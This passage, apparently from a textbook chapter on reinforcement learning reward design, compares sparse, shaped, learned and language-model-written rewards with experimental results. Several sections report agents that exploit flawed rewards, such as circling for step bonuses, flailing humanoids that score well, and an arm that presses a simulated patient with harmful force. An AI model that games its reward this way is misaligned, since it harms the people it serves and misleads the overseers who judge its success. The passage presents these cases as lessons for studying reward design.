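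Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. A distance reward differs from the success condition, which only requires the object to end up close enough to the target. It also penalises moving the box the wrong way, so an agent that can't yet control the box may learn not to touch it. They saw this in some runs.

An agent penalised for the squared distance between the box and its target could learn to leave the box alone. If the box is 30 cm from the target and an untrained agent knocks it 5 cm in a random direction, the squared distance rises on average from 900 to 925 cm², so the agent does better by not moving the box. With the sparse reward, a failed push scores no lower than doing nothing, so the agent can keep practising.

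The penalty for clumsy pushes seems to better explain the failure on the pushing task. The best policy under these distance rewards would still move the box to the target and keep it there, so the agent probably failed to learn that policy. The test was also narrow, because it replaced the success reward with simple formulas instead of adding them to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that earlier successes with shaping had needed more complicated rewards, such as one with five terms for stacking bricks.

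Even the size of a sparse reward can matter with HER. Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, added random penalties or bonuses to the rewards in the sliding task. Extra penalties improved the results up to a point, and bonuses of 1 made them worse. When the agent received this bonus at every step, a failed step earned 0 and a success 1, but a relabelled success still earned 0, the same as an ordinary failure. The experiments used only one random seed, so the exact pattern may be partly chance.

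### Constant penalties on simulated and real robots

HER needs goals that the program can swap, but some tasks may need no special method. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC to move a simulated two-joint arm to a target, with the same settings for three rewards:

- The guiding reward was 1 at each step inside the target and minus the distance to it at other steps.
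- The contact reward was 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere.
- The minimum-time reward was −1 per step until the arm reached the target and almost stopped, which ended the episode.

Episodes with the guiding and contact rewards always lasted 1,000 steps. The agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also gave the most variable results across 30 runs. But after training, the minimum-time policies reached an easy target about three times as fast and a smaller, harder one twice as fast. They also stayed inside the target longer.

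On the harder task, the minimum-time policies even had a higher return on the guiding reward than the policies trained with it. SAC had therefore not found the best policy for the guiding reward, so the weaker results with that reward were at least partly a failure of learning. Judged only by the early learning curves, the guiding reward would have seemed the better choice.

Sparsity alone doesn't explain the advantage, because the contact reward is also sparse and its policies did about as well as those trained with guiding rewards, or only slightly better. The minimum-time version also ended episodes differently. Its agents had to stop at the target and started over after each success, whereas the other agents could spend much of an episode already at the target.

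#### Choosing the time limit

When a minimum-time agent ran out of time, Vasan and colleagues moved the arm to a new starting position but kept the same target and continued the episode. Each reset added a penalty for the time it would take on a real robot. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that ran out of time three times and then reached the target in 25 steps had a return of −385. Because a time-out did not end the episode, the researchers could treat the limit as a setting of the algorithm rather than part of the task.

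A long limit gives the agent more time to find the target but can also leave it stuck somewhere unhelpful. To choose a limit, Vasan and colleagues ran an untrained, random policy for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. In simulation, limits that produced more hits led to better learning. They judged ten hits to be enough for SAC with their settings. At that rate, about one in eight training batches of 256 steps contains a success.

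By this standard, the ten-choice task from the beginning of this section is too hard. With ten steps per episode, 20,000 random steps amount to 2,000 episodes, of which about two succeed. A task with eight choices would give almost ten successes in the same number of steps.

The researchers then used the rule to train four real robots from camera images, with −1 at every step.

| Robot | What ended an episode | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 random steps | Training steps |
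|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | A bean bag filled over 12% of the image | 3 s | 12.6 | 60,000 |
| | | 6 s | 13.0 | |
| | | 30 s | 7.8 | |
| UR5 arm | A red target filled over 1.5% of the image | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create mobile robot | A green note filled at least 20% of the image | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector mobile robot | A centred charger symbol filled about 25% of the image | 30 s | 11.0 | 160,000 |

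All four robots learned their tasks, the slowest after about four and a half hours of experience. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were slightly faster than policies trained with a guiding reward and stayed on the target longer. These tasks only required a robot to move itself to a target, so random movement succeeded fairly often. The results are weaker evidence about tasks such as threading a nut, where a random policy might never succeed.

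### Sparse rewards for harder manipulation in 2026

Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNIST*, trained a simulated arm on 20 assembly tasks, including inserting pegs, meshing gears and threading nuts. They used PPO and gave a reward of 1 when a part was within a millimetre of its assembled position, minus a small charge for large or forceful movements. To make success possible early on, they started episodes from many different states. In some the part lay loose on the table, and in others the arm already held it or had partly assembled it. Their program favoured starting states where the policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, choosing each with a probability proportional to

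$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the recent success rate from that state and ε is a small number that keeps every state in use. Apart from ε, a state with a 50 per cent success rate has a weight of 0.5, and one with a 1 per cent success rate has a weight of 0.1.

For comparison, the researchers added shaping terms for moving the gripper close to the part and for aligning the part with its target.

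| Training | Success without shaping | Success with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all 20 tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| A separate policy for each task, average | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| A separate policy for the smallest nut | At most 0.3% | 45.0% |

The averages for separate policies combine two opposite effects, because shaping helped on tasks where the agent rarely succeeded without it and mostly lowered success on the others. Without shaping, three policies for small parts almost never succeeded, mainly because the parts were hard to pick up. The other 17 must therefore have averaged about 96 per cent, higher than the best of the shaped policies, at 93.6 per cent. On the three hard tasks, shaping raised success to at least 45 per cent.

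A single policy without shaping solved even the three hard tasks, presumably because it could reuse what it had learned from larger parts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the shaping terms did so badly here because they favoured different partial solutions for different shapes.

The size of the shaping terms may also have contributed. Each had a weight of 0.01, and an attempt could last 375 steps. If both terms can approach 1, an arm that holds an aligned part without inserting it could collect a total reward of up to 7.5 before discounting, while success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. This can't be the whole explanation, since separate policies with the same terms did fairly well.

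More experience narrowed the gap. With 256,000 copies of the simulation running at once, the shared policy reached 97.4 per cent without shaping and 77.4 per cent with it. When the program chose starting states uniformly, these figures dropped to 84.3 and 34.3 per cent. All these results come from simulation, so it is not yet clear how well the policies would work on a physical board.

Without such carefully chosen starting states, standard algorithms can still fail almost completely. *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026) tested PPO, SAC and SAC with HER on four simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, and none succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time. Contrastive methods did better. They train a network to distinguish states that followed an action from states elsewhere in the data. The agent then chooses actions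 that the network rates as likely to lead to the goal, so it needs no separate reward. Like HER, these methods learn from whatever states the agent happened to reach.

Shen and colleagues improved on earlier contrastive methods by training more often on moments around contact between the robot and the object. This raised the success rate for picking up and placing an object from about 31 to 57 per cent. In air hockey on a real table, their policy hit 12 of 20 targets, compared with five for the best earlier method and none for PPO or any version of SAC. The designer must supply a rough distance at which contact happens, but this affects only which data the algorithm trains on most often.

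A different approach is to start from a formal description of the task. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) trained a group of policies by directly improving how well their behaviour satisfied that description. On a task called Unlock, the method succeeded 87.67 per cent of the time, while PPO and SAC never succeeded.

### The argument for shaping

Supporters of shaping argue that success is too rare to find by chance, that designers know what progress looks like, and that the reward is a good place to put this knowledge.

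Whether success is too rare depends on the starting policy, the starting states and the time limit as well as the task. A designer can check by counting successes before training, which took Vasan and colleagues about half an hour at most for each robot. If the count is close to zero, this part of the argument is right, and encouraging the agent to explore more widely may not help. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that an agent flipping 40 bits already visits many different patterns, but there are too many possible patterns for it to find the right one.

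Designers usually know something about progress, such as that a robot must pick up a peg before inserting it. They are less likely to foresee the detours that a good solution needs. When Zhang and colleagues' policy held a peg by the middle, it dropped the peg and picked it up again near one end, which left enough of it free to go into the hole. Their shaping term for closeness gave the most reward when the gripper was near the centre of the part, so it would have favoured the grip that did not work. Even a detailed measure of progress can be wrong, and *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) notes that inaccurate estimates can lead a policy to states that look like success but are not.

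In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against using the reward to teach an agent how to do a task. They write that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program rewarded for taking pieces, for example, may learn to take them even when this loses the game. The designer can still supply knowledge about how to play in other ways, such as by giving the program a sensible starting policy.

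Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto depart from their own advice in the same book. To encourage exploration in an agent called Dyna-Q+, they replace the reward r with

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried an action and κ sets the size of the bonus. If κ is 0.01, an action that the agent has not tried for 10,000 steps gets a bonus of 1. One could defend this bonus on the ground that it contains no advice about how to do the task. But it is still a change to the reward that helps the agent learn and does not describe the goal, so even the authors of the rule found a reason to break it.

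### The argument against shaping

Opponents reply that shaping usually changes which policy is best in ways designers cannot predict, and that designers could put the same knowledge somewhere safer.

Booth and colleagues agree that improvised shaping typically changes the best policy. Potential-based shaping avoids this, but designers seldom use it. Supporters of shaping can also answer that the best policy matters little if training never gets close to it. For the smallest nut, a policy that succeeds 45 per cent of the time is more useful than one that almost never succeeds, even if shaping has lowered the best performance the policy could reach. The same reasoning applies when training time is short. *Event2Reward* (2026) compared several rewards on six real-robot tasks after 30 minutes of training. On five of the tasks, a dense reward learned from data led to higher average success than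 a sparse one.

The Hungry Thirsty study gives good support to the claim that designers cannot foresee a reward's effects. In the hardest layout, more than half of the experts' rewards failed to encode the task. But designers don't have to foresee every effect if they can detect it afterwards by measuring success separately from the training reward. This requires longer training runs and a reliable measure of success.

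A sparse reward needs a reliable measure of success too. Vasan and colleagues' UR5 arm succeeded when red filled enough of the camera image, so another red object close to the camera might have counted. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) describes several tasks that use the same success condition for training and evaluation, such as lifting a cup to a height of 20 cm. This keeps the reward consistent with the evaluation, but the evaluation won't reveal a flaw in the condition. For example, a policy that lifts the cup upside down would count as successful in both.

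Designers can put their knowledge in safer places than the reward, such as starting states, demonstrations and relabelled goals. A mistake in any of these can slow or misdirect learning, but it doesn't change the reward, so the best policy stays the same. However, relabelling needs a suitable algorithm and goals that the program can swap. Starting an episode with a half-assembled part is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot someone has to put the part there. Demonstrations take a person's time and may not be enough.

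Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, tested whether shaping can add something to demonstrations. They compared their method with MoDem, an earlier method that learns from demonstrations and a sparse reward. SLOPE adds potential-based shaping, using the agent's own value estimates as the potential and tilting them upwards so that rare successes count for more. After about an hour of training on a real robot arm, with some human intervention, the results over 20 trials per task were:

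| Method | Press a button | Push a cube | Grasp a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| MoDem | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| SLOPE | 100% | 65% | 65% |

SLOPE also makes smaller changes to how the agent plans and stores successes, but in simulation, removing the shaping and the upward tilt hurt performance far more than removing these changes. General exploration bonuses were less dependable. In simulation, bonuses for novelty or uncertainty helped the agent pick up and place an object, but all three that Li and colleagues tried made it worse at inserting a peg, which requires precise movements. SLOPE did well on both tasks. Its success supports shaping, but not hand-made shaping, since the designer never had to define progress.

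## Rewards learned from data or written by language models

People call a reward "learned" if it comes from any of several methods that replace writing one by hand. One method is to fit a reward to data about what people want, such as their choices between clips of behaviour. Another is to try many rewards and keep the one that trains the best agent, whether or not it describes the task. Since about 2023, designers have also asked language models to write rewards as code, usually as part of this kind of search.

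A fitted reward is an estimate of what people want and can be wrong. A reward found by search only has to train good agents, but the designer needs a task metric, or a substitute for one, to tell which agents are good.

### Fitting a reward to people's choices

In the most common method of fitting, a person watches two clips and picks the better one. The program assumes that the clips have hidden returns G₁ and G₂, and that the chance of the person preferring the first is a logistic function of the difference:

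$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

A neural network assigns a reward to each step of a clip, and the clip's return is the sum of these rewards. A person comparing two clips is assumed to have a 50 per cent chance of preferring the first if the returns are equal, 73 per cent if the first clip's return is higher by 1, and 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

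In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Each agent learned from the current reward model, using A2C for the games and another policy gradient algorithm for the robots. Meanwhile, the program sent people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and kept refitting the model to their answers.

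The researchers trained several copies of the model on different samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. They also asked people about the pairs for which the copies' predictions differed most, but choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of video clips, and allows for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. Without this allowance, if the predicted total rewards of two clips differ by 10, the probability that a person chooses the clip with the lower reward is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistaken answer would distort the reward model badly. With the allowance, the probability is about 5 per cent.

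Contractors gave the feedback after reading a description of one or two sentences. They needed between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and their answers covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. Agents learned most of the tasks without receiving the real reward. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot also learned to do a backflip, for which there was no obvious reward formula.

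On some tasks, agents trained on the learned reward did better than agents trained on the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people's choices may have produced a better-shaped reward. In Enduro, a racing game that gives points for overtaking, people tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another, so the agent could earn reward before it had overtaken anyone. The researchers judged the agents by the game's own score, so the better results mean that the learned reward was easier for that algorithm to learn from, rather than that it described the goal better.

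Collecting answers throughout training also mattered. An agent may find behaviour that the reward model scores too highly because nobody has judged anything like it. Continued feedback let the researchers correct such errors before the agent exploited them for long.

### What the choices leave undetermined

Many different rewards can fit the same data, even if the data are unlimited. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which rewards fit the same data, for several kinds of data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

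If people compare whole episodes and their answers follow the logistic formula exactly, the answers determine the reward except for the reward on steps the agent can never reach and any potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential. Neither affects which policy is best. But shaping can speed up or slow down learning, so two rewards that fit the data equally well may not be equally easy to learn from.

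If people compare clips of any length, down to single steps, their answers determine the reward for every possible step. In practice the clips are usually of equal length, so the constant discussed earlier remains unknown. Christiano and colleagues set it by convention, normalizing their rewards to average zero.

How often people mistakenly choose the worse of two clips indicates how much the clips' returns differ. If someone prefers one clip to another 73 per cent of the time, the returns differ by 1. A person who never made mistakes would choose the better clip every time, however small the difference, so their choices would show only which clip was better.

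Suppose a person always ranks a fast delivery above a slow one and a slow one above a broken parcel. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 10, 9 and 0. Under both, a risky route with equal chances of a fast delivery and a broken parcel is worth 5 on average. This is better than a certain slow delivery under the first reward, where the slow delivery is worth 1, but worse under the second, where it is worth 9.

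Skalse and colleagues conclude that even perfectly consistent comparisons can be too ambiguous to identify the best policy when actions have uncertain outcomes. Most of the other kinds of data they study are sufficient if the agent stays in the environment the data came from. People's mistakes carry extra information, but it is reliable only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula, and real people's mistakes may not.

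Demonstrations are more ambiguous. A perfect expert shows which actions are best but not by how much. That is enough to find a best policy in the same environment, but may not be in a new one. For example, a delivery robot might have a shortcut that is wet half the time and dry otherwise. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as 2 when dry and 0 when wet, so an expert would behave identically under either. In a town where the shortcut is wet 90 per cent of the time, the averages are 1 and 0.2, and the robot's best route may depend on which reward it learned.

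Skalse and colleagues prove this for rewards that depend on the next state. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly could give that action any average reward. Comparisons of trajectories leave less ambiguity because people see which outcome occurred, but the comparisons provide no information about outcomes that were impossible in the original environment. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

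### Treating a hand-written reward as evidence

A reward written by a designer can also serve as data. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, assumes that the designer has particular training environments in mind and checks that the reward works there. The agent should therefore treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a complete statement of it.

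Let R̃ be the written reward and R* the intended one. The method assumes that the designer is more likely to write R̃ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde R \mid R^{*}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, G^{*}(\tilde R)\right)$$

Here G*(R̃) is the return, measured by the intended reward, of a policy trained on R̃. The parameter β reflects how reliably the designer picks good rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer which intended rewards could explain the written one.

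Suppose a designer tests a robot on land with only grass and dirt paths, and the robot later encounters lava. The designer's reward has no term for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally treats lava as worth 0. But intended rewards that give lava −10, 0 or 10 would all have produced the same behaviour during testing, so the written reward doesn't show which one the designer intended.

This uncertainty protects the robot only if the robot is also cautious, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case. If the shortest route crosses one square of lava and a detour lowers the total reward by 4, a robot that averages the three possibilities still values lava at 0 and crosses it. A cautious robot takes the detour, because its worst case is −4, compared with −10 for the lava. The same caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar surface that was harmless or even useful.

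### Searching for the reward that trains the best agent

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) searched for rewards in the original version of Hungry Thirsty, where each agent lived for 75,000 steps. They tried 3,240 rewards, each made of four numbers between −1 and 1. For each reward, they trained Q-learning agents in many layouts of food and water, counted the steps without hunger, and used the results from the best learning rate and exploration rate.

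A reward that was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the agents explored less without negative rewards, which encourage exploration when Q-values start near zero. Rewards that could also penalise hunger did better, but the best ones also depended on whether the agent was thirsty.

The winning reward was the shaped one shown earlier, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. A hungry agent loses 0.05 per step when thirsty but only 0.01 when not, so drinking increases its reward by 0.04 per step until thirst returns. With a discount factor of 0.99, this increase adds up to about 0.37 on average, less than the 0.5 the agent receives for a single step of being neither hungry nor thirsty. The agent therefore has a reason to drink before it learns that drinking makes eating possible, but it still does better by going to eat.

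Only rewards that penalised thirst beat the best reward without a separate thirst term, and the results peaked at a penalty of 0.04. With larger penalties, agents spent more time free of thirst but ate less. Drinking was not a goal in itself, but it helps wherever the food and water are, so a reward that works across all layouts can encourage it while each agent learns the locations for itself.

In a second game, two boxes contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening a box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards penalised hunger less when a box was half open, so agents practised opening boxes and were ready when the food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

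Singh and colleagues could test every combination of values because their rewards had so few parameters. A reward with eight weights and ten possible values for each would have 100 million combinations. Later researchers used evolutionary and gradient methods to search more efficiently, but they often had to restrict the form of the reward or train a very large number of agents.

### Asking a language model to write the reward

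A language model can narrow the search by proposing rewards that make sense for the task. Eureka, the 2023 system introduced earlier, works as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions.
2. The program trains a policy with each reward and scores it on the task metric.
3. It keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.
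4. It gives the language model that score and a summary of how each term in the reward changed during training.
5. The language model uses this feedback to write a new batch, and the process repeats.

The summary helps locate problems. If a term for reaching the button rises during training but a term for pressing it stays at zero, the language model can work on the second term.

#### Comparing the methods

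Many systems have changed parts of this loop, but their developers tested them in different ways. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing them. The researchers tested six methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with the language model Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four.

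The REvolve method did best overall. It keeps several groups of promising rewards and combines them, instead of refining only the current best one. The other methods did about equally well, and none consistently beat the rest.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices by adding each to existing methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training when its return under its own reward was highest, not the final policy
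- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

Most of the others, including several of the researchers' own ideas, had small or uncertain effects. Adding a few simple choices to one of the existing methods produced two new methods that outperformed all six, even on tasks the researchers had not used to develop them.

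When Eureka was allowed to test 16 rewards, results on seven of ten tasks were similar whether the language model wrote the rewards all at once or revised them over several rounds. On the other three tasks, writing all the rewards at once gave the worst results.

The search also didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the best reward moved significantly closer to the benchmark's in one case and further away in ten. The distance measure ignored potential-based shaping and scale, so differences in either can't explain the result. A reward's distance from the benchmark's was almost unrelated to how well its policy scored. As in Hungry Thirsty, the search found rewards that trained good agents without recovering the reward that defined success.

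#### How generated rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* looks at individual failures in small grid worlds where an agent must, for example, fetch a key and open a door. The researchers trained PPO agents for 3,000 episodes with rewards written by a small language model. For the revised rewards, they gave the model the results of short training runs and let it change its reward up to three times. The table shows average success over ten runs.

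| Task | No shaping | First generated reward | Revised reward | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

A common failure was to reward routine actions too much. On DoorKey, one generated reward gave 0.02 for each step forward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that keeps walking can get a discounted return of almost 2, about twice the maximum reward for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. Other generated rewards contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

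Much of the improvement from revising the rewards came from better instructions, rather than from the language model learning from its mistakes. When the researchers asked for revisions and gave the model only the success rate and average reward, success on KeyCorridor was 11.5 per cent. Adding a fixed list of common failures raised it to 70.7 per cent. Also adding a diagnosis of each reward's problem raised it to 86.7 per cent, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

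The researchers then gave the language model full instructions and the list of failures from the beginning. Across three language models and two tasks, revision made no statistically significant difference in any of the six comparisons after correction for multiple tests. Generating four rewards and selecting among them was also competitive. On DoorKey, an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in results came from differences between the generated rewards rather than chance in training, although the estimate had a wide uncertainty range.

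#### The average and the best

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the results of complete searches also depend on luck. They ran Eureka and their own system, LEARN-Opt, ten times each on five simulated control tasks, using a small language model and A2C. They then retrained agents with each final reward and compared them with agents trained on the simulator's default reward. On average, both systems did worse than the default on all five tasks, but on three of them, the best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the default.

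The small language model may partly explain the contrast with Eureka's better-known successes. A system that fails on average can still be useful if the designer can run ten attempts and identify the best one. LEARN-Opt avoids a human-written metric by having language models write three evaluation programs, which vote on the rewards within each run. Cardenoso and Caarls still used their own metrics to compare the final results.

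### Judging the trained policies

Automating the reward therefore makes the designer's judgement of the policies more important. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of policies trained in their comparison to check whether high benchmark scores meant good behaviour. They rated whether each policy completed its task and whether it moved as they expected.

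On two tasks with a simulated humanoid, walking and crawling, nine of the 67 policies earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward target. The raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally, for example by flailing frantically. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward. The problem therefore lay in the benchmark's reward as well as in the training.

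In another simulation, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

A person watching the video might not notice this, because force is hard to see. The raters' judgements of completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple tasks such as opening a drawer, but at 0.36 on tasks that involved helping patients. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, was about as close to the benchmark score as the human raters on poor policies, but its error was almost twice as large as theirs on good ones. A search that relies on such a model may therefore lose useful feedback once its policies become good. These figures are rough because the study had only two human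 raters, both of whom were its authors.

#### Racing without a task metric

Some tasks start without a satisfactory metric. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent that would win races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. They compared their agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

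In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and the system kept the overall winner. One of the researchers then watched that agent and wrote comments for the next round.

The researchers repeated the whole process ten times. They disqualified agents that spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

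| Method | Agents that qualified | Agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system, with a language model's comments instead | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments helped most in keeping the agents within the rules. Without them, the agents tended to collide too much or leave the track, even though the instructions mentioned rules and sportsmanship. A person had to watch only one agent per round, which is much less work than designing a reward by hand, but the system depended heavily on that person's judgement.

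The vision-language model was better at choosing between agents. It agreed with experienced players 74 per cent of the time, while the players agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. When the model was given only video, its agreement with the players fell to 63 per cent.

The system chose which five rewards to train on by using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well each reward agreed with past comparisons. Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict which reward would train the better agent. Each run collected at most 40, so this filter probably contributed little.

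### Using a preference model as a potential

A learned preference model is much less risky to use when the designer already has a sparse reward for success. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* compares two ways of combining them. In both, a small vision-language model picks which of two images is closer to the goal, and a neural network learns from these choices to score images. One method adds the score directly to the task reward, and the other uses it as a potential.

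Suppose the task reward is 1 for each step on which a button is pressed. The network scores a gripper hovering over the button at 0.9 and, by mistake, a pressed button at −0.3. If these scores are added directly to the task reward, hovering earns 0.9 per step and pressing earns 0.7. If they are used as potentials instead, with γ = 0.99, hovering earns −0.009 per step and keeping the button pressed earns 1.003. Moving from hovering to pressing reduces the reward by about 1.2 once, which the agent recovers within two steps.

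The experiments trained SAC agents on simulated robot tasks, with five runs per method. Adding the score directly and using it as a potential both improved on the sparse reward when the task was opening a window or a microwave. On pressing a button, turning a stove knob and flipping a light switch, adding the score directly interfered with learning, but using it as a potential still helped. On the button task, the potential also led to better results than a dense reward that people had written and that was not potential-based.

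The vision-language models chose correctly 59 per cent of the time on the button task and between 60 and 75 per cent on the kitchen tasks. They did no better than chance on the tasks of opening a drawer and opening a door. One of the models chose the second image in more than 80 per cent of pairs, although the researchers had shown every pair in both orders. On the drawer and door tasks, the potential gave only a slight improvement over the sparse reward, but adding the score directly made the results worse than using no score.

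The researchers tested larger errors by replacing the vision-language model with a program that gave the right answer a fixed share of the time. On the door task, agents learned faster when at least 60 per cent of the answers were right. When fewer than half were right, agents tended to do worse early on than with the sparse reward alone. Even when every answer was wrong, agents learned the task and eventually did better than those with the sparse reward alone. The researchers suggest that even a wrong potential may have made the agents explore more.

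This protection requires a task reward that is already correct. For the simulated robot's backflip, only people's choices defined success, so errors in the learned reward could change the task itself.

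## Why one change in reward affects algorithms differently

Two rewards can have the same best policy and still be very different to learn from. In a continuing task (one that never ends), this can happen when we multiply every reward by a positive constant k, add a constant c to every reward, or add potential-based shaping with a potential Φ. Each change affects the true values in a simple way.

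| Change to the reward | New value of action a in state s | New advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by k | k Q(s, a) | k times the old one |
| Add c | Q(s, a) + c/(1 − γ) | Unchanged |
| Add a potential Φ | Q(s, a) − Φ(s) | Unchanged |

None of these changes alters the order of the actions in any state, so an agent that knew the true values would act as before. The exception, described earlier, is that an added constant can change the best policy in a task that ends. But learning algorithms start with wrong values and correct them a little at a time, so whether a change matters depends on the starting values and how the algorithm corrects them.

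### Multiplying the reward

Scaling all the rewards by a positive constant does not change the choices of an ε-greedy Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero. If the rewards are ten times as large, every update is ten times as large, and so is every entry at every point in training. The same action therefore has the highest entry in each state.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant can change how an agent explores if its value estimates don't start at zero. Suppose they start at 5 and the best true value is 1. The estimates are too high, which makes the agent try every action. If the designer multiplies the rewards by ten, the best true value becomes 10, and the same starting estimates are too low to encourage this exploration.

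A deep value network such as DQN is more sensitive to reward scale. Its outputs start near zero, so multiplying the rewards by ten makes the early errors and gradients about ten times as large and the squared loss about 100 times as large. A learning rate that suited the old rewards may now make training unstable. The widely used Adam optimiser removes much of this problem by scaling its steps according to the recent size of the gradients. However, the steps then stay the same size while the target is ten times as far away.

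Schaul and colleagues found that one algorithm's losses on 57 Atari games could differ by ten orders of magnitude between games. A common remedy is to clip every reward to between −1 and 1, but then a reward of 100 counts the same as a reward of 1, which can change the best policy.

Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation can also go wrong. If an episode gives 1 at each of 100 steps, the standard deviation is zero, although the undiscounted return falls from 100 at the start to 1 at the last step. Schaul and colleagues instead divide the network's errors by σ, where

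$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathrm{E}[G^2]$$

and γ counts as 0 at the last step of an episode. In this example, Var(γ) is 0.0099 and the average squared return is about 3,384, so σ is about 5.8. The method was most useful when one network had to learn several values with different scales.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gave an early warning about reward scale. Researchers using DDPG, the actor-critic algorithm from the hindsight experiments, often multiplied rewards by 0.1. Henderson and colleagues tried a range of multipliers and found large effects, but no multiplier worked consistently across environments. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. The effect of scaling also changed when they added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network.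 Since the task stayed the same, this suggests that the problem came from the network and its gradients.

#### Policy gradients and PPO

In REINFORCE, multiplying the rewards by k multiplies the gradient by k, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by k. Most modern implementations avoid this by normalising the advantages in each batch:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Adv}}_t = \frac{\mathrm{Adv}_t - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

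Here μ and σ are the batch's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Advantages of −2 and 2 become −1 and 1, as do advantages of −200 and 200. GRPO does something similar within a group of answers to one prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that normalisation changes the direction of the exact gradient and that μ and σ are noisy in small batches. Normalisation can also enlarge trivial differences, since advantages of −0.001 and 0.001 also become −1 and 1.

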